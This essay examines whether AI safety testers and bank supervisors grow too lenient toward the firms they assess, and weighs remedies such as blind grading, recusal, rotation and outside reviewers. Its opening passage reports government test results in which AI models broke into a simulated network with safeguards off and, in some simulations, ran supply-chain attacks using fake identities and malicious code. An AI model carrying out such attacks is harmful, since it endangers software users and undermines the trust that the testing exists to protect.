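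The institute had more discretion in how it described the results. It had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, the network had no human defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. A lenient institute could have stressed these points to play down the danger. The British institute disclosed them but still called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and said there was no evidence that progress would slow, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). De Zoete admitted that staff had expected the network to hold out much longer.

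Still, the report did not contradict OpenAI. The company had itself rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch about two weeks earlier, and the institute said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. A finding that a model is exceptionally good at hacking may also please its maker, because it shows how capable the model is.

In a September finding, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust, in 29.2% of the institute's simulations. It created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. No real systems were involved. Because this finding concerns the model's behavior, a developer would find it harder to take as a compliment than a finding about the model's skill. It is therefore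 better evidence that the institute will publish results a developer would dislike.

### How much a critical report counts

Suppose an impartial evaluator that found a serious flaw would publish it 80% of the time, and a lenient one 40% of the time. If a reader initially thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be either, one such publication should lower the reader's estimate of the chance that it is lenient from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or about 33%. But if the finding also flatters the developer, a lenient evaluator might be just as likely to publish it, and the estimate should stay at 50%. METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey and the institute's finding about fake identities are therefore stronger evidence of impartiality than a finding that a model is powerful.

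Several critical reports are stronger evidence against leniency than one, but weaker than they would be if they were independent. The same few people may have written them, or an evaluator may be strict about one subject and lenient about another.

A critical report can still be too mild. An examiner who demands $70 million from a bank that needs $100 million is being lenient, even if the bank's own figure was $40 million. Similarly, METR could have corrected Anthropic's wording and still been too willing to agree that catastrophic risk was low. Nothing in the published evidence suggests that METR was too willing, but readers would need the redacted material, and an impartial judgement of it, to rule this out. The reports are strong evidence against the idea that evaluators simply repeat what developers say, but only moderate evidence against a smaller bias.

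### Access and political pressure

Voluntary access could make an institute lenient even if its staff disliked the people at the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute relies on companies' goodwill. A tester who fears losing access to the next model therefore has a reason to be lenient about the current one. This incentive is material, because the institute needs access to stay useful, and a law guaranteeing access would remove it.

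Political pressure could have a similar effect. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the American centre's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC News notes. Some critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and its acting director also heads its parent institute.

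In August Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. If a politician stopped them, the industry might benefit as much as if testers had grown too fond of developers, but the testers would have done nothing wrong. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which could mean that the company wants serious testing or that it expects to get on well with this particular tester. In September President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not said how it will monitor them. A centre under political control can't easily do that monitoring, whatever its staff think of the companies.

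The table shows which changes should make an overly mild report stricter, depending on why it was mild.

| Cause of the mildness | A law guarantees access | A new government takes office | Graders don't know the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy for one developer's staff | No change | No change | Stricter |
| Assumptions shared across the field | No change | No change | No change |
| Fear of losing access | Stricter | No change | Mostly stricter |
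| Political pressure | No change | Possibly stricter | Stricter only if politicians favour certain firms |

Hiding the developer's name would therefore not be enough to separate sympathy from fear of losing access. Including open-weight models could help, because anyone can download their files and the developers can't punish a tester by withholding them. If testers were as lenient about an open-weight model made by former colleagues as about a closed one, fear of losing access would be a poor explanation. The comparison would need care, because open-weight models may also differ in ability and often come from other countries.

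### Tests that institutes could run

An institute could begin with written material, such as developers' safety arguments and records of what their models did in tests. Researchers would remove the developers' names from half the copies and ask staff to rate, from 0 to 10, how well the evidence supports a claim that the model is safe. Suppose arguments from a familiar developer average 6 with the name hidden, and those from an unfamiliar developer average 5. With the names visible, the averages are 7 and 5. The familiar developer's arguments seem to be one point better in themselves, and its name adds another point.

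Only a few developers build frontier models, so an expert may recognise a model from its style. Researchers could ask graders to guess the developer and look separately at the ratings from those who guessed wrong. They could also have graders rate short extracts, though these may leave out details that matter.

Hiding developers' names from graders can't reveal a bias in favor of all developers. To test for one, researchers could give the same evidence to institute staff and to equally skilled people from outside the AI safety community, such as specialists in computer security or aviation safety. If the institute's staff were consistently more lenient, shared assumptions could be the reason, but the staff might also understand the models better. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could plant errors in some of the safety arguments. Staff who were more lenient because they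 understood the models better should still find the errors.

Evaluators could also keep their drafts and count how many changes make the text milder or harsher after a developer comments. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 18 out of 20 making it milder would be about 1 in 5,000, though it would be higher if one comment led to several related changes. Such a result might also mean that the first draft was too harsh, so someone without ties to either side would have to check whether each change made the text more accurate.

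Finally, testers could record what they expect before each test. De Zoete's staff expected Zero Energy to last longer, and the AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027. One underestimate is weak evidence of favouritism, since forecasters outside the institute may have made the same mistake. If testers kept underestimating models from developers they knew well but judged other models accurately, that would be much harder to explain without some kind of favouritism.

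## Remedies and what they cost

Researchers have tested few remedies for cultural capture directly. Most proposals come from efforts to stop bribery, job-seeking or one-sided lobbying. Kwak calls cultural capture an unavoidable by-product of contact that regulators need, and asks how anyone could stop a regulator from wanting to stay on decent terms with people she will keep meeting. An agency that reduces this contact learns less about the firms it regulates.

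### Distance and expertise

Kwak cites work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that how much an agency learns from a firm's behaviour can depend on how close their preferences are. Suppose a bank's managers discover that its property loans are a little weaker than its accounts show. If they expect the examiner to ask for slightly higher reserves, they may tell her. If they expect her to stop all their property lending, they will probably keep quiet. An examiner with no sympathy for the bank may therefore learn less about it.

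The size of her errors depends on both her bias and how much her judgements vary around their average:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose each bank needs a reserve of $100 million. Examiners who are close to the banks understand the loans well but are too sympathetic, so they demand $85 million on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million. Distant examiners demand the right amount on average, but they know less about the loans, so their standard deviation is $25 million. The root-mean-square error, which counts both bias and spread, is about $18 million for the close examiners and $25 million for the distant ones. If the demands follow a bell curve, close examiners leave about 7% of banks short by more than $30 million, and distant examiners leave about 12%.

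The distant examiners do better for the banking system as a whole. If their errors are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel out, and total reserves will usually be within $500 million of the $10 billion required. The close examiners all err in the same direction and leave the system about $1.5 billion short. Close examiners may therefore be safer when banks get into trouble one at a time, but more dangerous when a recession hits them all at once.

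In *Captured by financial institutions?*, Mosk (2021) rejects a ban on contact between policymakers and the finance industry because policymakers would lose the industry's expertise. Some American banks took more risk after their supervisor closed its local offices, which suggests that distance between supervisors and banks can do harm.

### Changing whom supervisors identify with

An agency can try to strengthen its staff's professional identity, for example by training them together, offering long careers in supervision and promoting people who find problems. The Dutch studies suggest that this could help, since sector identification mattered less among supervisors with a strong professional identity. But the studies measured existing identities and did not test whether strengthening them reduces leniency. Sah argues that pride in being professional can also make people careless about their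 own conflicts of interest.

Kwak suggests that prosecuting bankers, where the facts warrant it, could reduce the prestige of finance. That might make regulators less eager to belong to the bankers' world. But choosing cases for their effect on an industry's image would be unfair to the defendants, so the loss of prestige can only be a side effect.

When a regulator recruits people from varied backgrounds, fewer of them will think of the industry as "we", and people with different training are less likely to make the same mistakes. Jansen and Aelen (2015), in *Biases in supervision*, recommend diverse teams for this reason. Both worked at the Dutch central bank and drew partly on their experience as supervisors. They warn that scientists disagree about whether diversity improves decisions, and that too much of it can make decisions worse.

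Someone who has never worked in finance may also need years to learn how a bank hides losses, and hiring her doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen. The International Monetary Fund employed financial specialists before the crisis, but its macroeconomists undervalued their skills.

### Loosening personal ties

Rotation moves examiners to a different firm every few years, so friendships have less time to form and examiners don't have to face the same managers indefinitely. The supermarket cashiers responded most to colleagues they would keep meeting, which is some reason to expect rotation to work. But an examiner who needs a year to understand a large bank will spend a third of her time learning if she moves every three years, and a fifth if she moves every five. Staggering the moves would at least leave someone on each team who knows the bank.

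An agency can also limit how long its staff work inside a firm, or have colleagues at head office make the final decisions. Staff who visit for two weeks will learn less from informal conversations than those who have a desk there. When head office makes the decisions, staff at the firm can only advise, and the Chinese banking reform suggests that officials in that position may hold back what they know.

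Waiting periods restrict what officials can do after they leave. Mosk describes the European Union's rules as of 2020. For 18 months after leaving office, European commissioners needed permission to take a new job and could not lobby the European Commission. For 12 months, the most senior officials could not lobby on matters they had handled in their last three years. At the European Central Bank, waiting periods for high-level officials could last up to two years. These rules mostly did not cover contract staff, who made up a quarter of the Commission's workforce.

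The patent examiners' favouring of their future employers is good evidence that job prospects can corrupt decisions, and a ban on taking such jobs would remove that temptation. Kwak thinks longer lobbying bans could also weaken regulators' identification with the industry. That is plausible for people who would otherwise spend their last year at an agency planning a return to banking. But a lobbying ban doesn't change where regulators worked before they joined the agency or who their friends are.

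It may also discourage good candidates from applying, and it could remove a reason to be strict, since the SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues.

### Giving the other side access

Mosk counted 240 lobbying meetings that the European Commission's main finance officials disclosed between December 2019 and September 2020. Financial firms and their trade associations accounted for 55% of them and consumer groups for 4%. These counts don't prove that the meetings influenced officials, but in the averaging model described earlier, a far smaller gap in attention was enough to move a regulator towards the firm's estimate.

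Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism to correct such imbalances. It gives a public-interest group full access to the regulatory process and the right to take action against violations itself. For a bank, this could mean that a consumer group sees the same file as the examiner, attends her meetings with the managers, and can go to court if she lets a breach pass. Access alone won't persuade an examiner like Ines, who trusts a consumer group's memo less than an identical one from a bank, but the power to enforce would let the group act even if she never took it seriously.

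A group that meets a bank's managers every week could also come to sympathise with them. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition between groups to limit this risk, since a rival could offer to do the job better. That requires several groups with enough money and expertise, which consumers often lack. Supervisors also handle confidential information. If a group revealed that a bank was short of money, depositors might rush to withdraw theirs and cause the bank to fail.

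A public advocate, an official whose job is to argue for consumers, could keep such secrets more easily and wouldn't have to raise funds. But the industry could befriend the advocate too, and a government could appoint a weak one. Kwak notes that Daniel Schwarcz found both strengths and weaknesses in similar programmes for insurance customers. American agencies can also invite competing groups to negotiate a proposed rule together, under a law passed in 1990, but this doesn't help with judgements about individual firms.

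Transparency has fewer drawbacks. Mosk recommends a "legislative footprint", a record of who contributed to a law and how the text changed. Latvia requires a list of consultations with each draft law. Disclosure can also help researchers find problems. Using American lobbying records, the economist Thomas Lambert showed that banks that lobbied were 44.7% less likely to face a severe enforcement action. These banks had also taken more risks before the crisis, which suggests that the leniency was a mistake. But researchers can't tell from a list of meetings whether an official admired the people she met.

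### Challenging a shared picture of risk

When everyone in an agency learned the same theory, someone may have to be paid to question it. The legal scholars Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz proposed "regulatory contrarians", who would work independently within or alongside an agency and challenge its assumptions. Rajan's experience suggests that arguing well from a prestigious post isn't enough, because neither the Federal Reserve nor his own employer changed course. A contrarian would have a better chance if the agency had to answer her in writing and couldn't fire her for unwelcome criticism. Even then, her colleagues might stop listening to her because disagreeing is her job.

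Outside reviewers can check an agency's reasoning too. In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, reviews agencies' proposed rules. Kwak points out that its staff are generalists whose loyalties and contacts differ from those of a specialised agency's staff. But they don't normally see an examiner's decision to accept a bank's reserve, and working in the White House exposes them to other political pressures. Academic reviewers might know more research that contradicts the agency's view, though companies can influence academics as well.

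Jansen and Aelen recommend several ways for supervisors to counter their biases:

- Work with competing explanations. An examiner could write down what she would expect to find if a reserve were adequate, and what she would expect if the bank were hiding bad loans.
- Ask a colleague to argue against the proposed decision, and record everyone's opinion before the team agrees on one.
- Hold a "pre-mortem": imagine that the decision has already failed and work out what went wrong.
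- Look back at old decisions to see whether bias affected them.

They also reproduce a twelve-question checklist by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues, including "Do you know where the numbers come from?" and "Is the worst case bad enough?" One question is about self-interest and another is about the halo effect, the tendency to let one good impression influence everything else. None is specifically about ties to the firm, so an agency would have to add a question about them.

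Some evidence supports these methods. In an experiment that Kwak cites, researchers had people play opposing sides in a lawsuit and list the weaknesses in their own case. Listing them eliminated the participants' self-serving bias and made them settle more easily. But they knew which side they were on, whereas an examiner who has absorbed a bank's outlook thinks she is neutral. After tunnel vision among Dutch police and judicial authorities led to a probably wrongful imprisonment, the country's prosecution service began a programme to encourage dissent. This shows that officials took the problem seriously, but not that the programme prevented mistakes.

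Jansen and Aelen call the evidence on effectiveness inconclusive. An examiner can't do much about her own bias alone, because people recognise bias more easily in others than in themselves. Colleagues who share her assumptions may miss it too. If the checks become routine, people may complete them without thinking. Asking for more analysis can also become an excuse for delay, which Jansen and Aelen list as a bias in its own right.

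Detailed rules reduce the room for bias. Jansen and Aelen cite research in which American military judges relied less on intuition than many other judges, perhaps because of their technical backgrounds or their very detailed legal code. A fixed minimum reserve would similarly leave an examiner less scope to do a favour, but also less scope to act on a danger that the rule's writers had not foreseen.

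### What rules on jobs and money miss

The table applies four remedies to the examiners who each accepted a $40 million reserve when a stricter assessment called for $100 million. It assumes that $40 million is too low.

| Remedy | Ruth, who hopes to work for the bank | Omar, who missed a fact in 3,000 pages | Clara, who admires the head of risk | Ines, who feels kinship with bankers she hasn't met |
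|---|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent ban on joining the bank | Stricter | No change | No change | No change |
| A transfer to a bank where the examiner knows nobody | Depends on whether that bank might hire her | No change | Stricter | No change |
| A consumer group with full access and power to enforce | Probably stricter | Stricter if the group finds the fact | Probably stricter | Probably stricter |
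| A second review by people without ties | Reviewers may catch the error | Reviewers may catch the error | Reviewers may catch the error | Reviewers may catch the error |

Clara and Ines want nothing from the bank and would truthfully declare no financial interest in it. An agency staffed by people like them could pass every ethics inspection and still be too lenient.

Limits on gifts have a similar weakness. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues had attended dinners "where gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition". A tighter limit would reduce what companies could spend on the food, but good conversation may do more than an expensive meal to win an official's trust.

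### Disclosure and recusal in AI testing

The rules for British AI officials deal mainly with money and information. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out the terms for the chair of the AI Security Institute. He agreed to sell investments that conflicted with the institute's work, including his stake in Anthropic. The sale price was the value in June 2023, when he took the post, so he gained nothing from later growth. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information with outside interests. He could remain a partner in an investment firm but not take part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

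These are strong protections against material capture. They cost Hogarth a fortune, and similar terms could deter other investors and founders from public service.

The rules for officials who leave vary a good deal. In its published decisions for 2025, DSIT, the department then responsible for the institute, let its head of AI engineering join Anthropic the day after leaving. The conditions included a ban on using privileged information but no waiting period. A deputy director for international AI policy joined Anthropic less than three weeks after leaving, and was barred from contact with the British government for three months and from lobbying on Anthropic's behalf for a year. DSIT still allowed the official to maintain relationships with the government and work on its agreement with Anthropic. DSIT does not list either person as a member of the institute's staff.

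A total ban on contact would have made it harder for the government to work with a company whose models it wanted to test. But opinions also spread through the kind of contact the rule permits, so it protects against special favours much better than against a shared outlook.

According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the private evaluator Apollo Research refuses payment that depends on its results and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer out of evaluations of that developer. It generally asks clients to pay a fair market price. Its published rules don't cover friendships or past colleagues.

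Recusal works well when everyone can tell which decisions are affected. ARIA, the research funder that Matt Clifford chaired, was a paying customer of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said that Clifford took no part in the commercial discussions, which ARIA's executives handled separately. Nobody alleged that he had acted improperly. After he resigned, the Business and Trade Committee asked in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies.

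An institute could add recent colleagues and close friends to its recusal rules. For instance, a tester who left a developer last year might have to wait two years before judging its models. But if she shares assumptions with the whole field, she would have to recuse herself from every test.

### Finding experts without ties

An institute that rejected everyone with ties to a developer would lose many of the people who know how frontier models work. It could train more of its own staff, but that takes time, and they would still learn from much the same papers.

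Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise in government and civil society so that both depend less on companies. They suggest fully funding NIST, the American standards agency, and making public careers more attractive through better pay and training. One interviewee also called for public investment in AI infrastructure. This would let officials check more of what companies tell them. However, a government that wants experts quickly may have to hire them from those companies, which could bring in the outlook it hopes to avoid.

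They also want independent funding for universities, think tanks and private evaluators. If a public fund paid evaluators, Apollo wouldn't have to charge the companies it tests, and METR wouldn't have to work for them unpaid. But someone would have to decide who received the money, and a government could use that power to favour evaluators it liked. Evaluators would still need the companies' permission to test unreleased models.

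Most of the experts doubted that transparency alone would do much to curb industry influence. Transparency also carries a particular risk in AI safety, because a full account of how testers obtained instructions for a weapon could help someone build one. The Star reports that the British institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Such secrecy can be justified, but a company may then see findings that its critics can't. Giving a few outside reviewers confidential access would reduce this imbalance without making the details public.

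Wei and colleagues would also give civil society groups more access, especially before officials draft a proposal, because that is when everyone settles on how to frame the problem. A privacy group might ask why an institute tests for cyberattacks but not for leaks of personal data. But consultation takes time, and a model may be out of date before the process ends. Wei and colleagues accept that more research may be needed on how to involve people without slowing policy too much.

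They describe their proposals as preliminary, and many of their interviewees thought targeted remedies for cultural capture were largely impractical. They suggest recruiting policymakers from diverse backgrounds, changing agencies' cultures and making officials more aware of the problem. One expert said government ethics offices often don't know enough about AI companies to judge which jobs create a conflict. Training those offices would be cheap, but would mostly help with material interests.

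A second team from a field such as aviation safety, medicine or computer security could partly make up for the shortage of independent experts. It would review the first team's evidence before seeing its conclusions. Its members would know less about AI, but they could still be useful if they made different mistakes from the first team.

Suppose two teams from the same community share a blind spot, just as the teams in the earlier example shared a faulty tool. Each misses a serious danger 20% of the time, and both miss it about 11% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)²). Now suppose the second team comes from another field and misses the danger 40% of the time, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first team's. Both then miss it 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4). The institute is more likely to catch the danger with the outsiders as its second team, even though they miss it twice as often as a second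 team from the same community would.

Two teams may also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly objected to 10% of safe models and their errors were unrelated, 19% of safe models would draw an objection from at least one team. The institute would need time and staff to investigate those objections, and a way to stop its own specialists from dismissing the outsiders whenever the two groups disagreed.

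Britain's AI Security Institute already has some variety of expertise. Its web page lists experts in national security and machine learning on its advisory board, and a security firm helped build its hardest cyber test. But security specialists are more likely to notice a weak network than an unsupported assumption about how society should use AI. To check such assumptions, an institute would need people who don't take the building of frontier models for granted, and would have to give them enough access to make specific criticisms.
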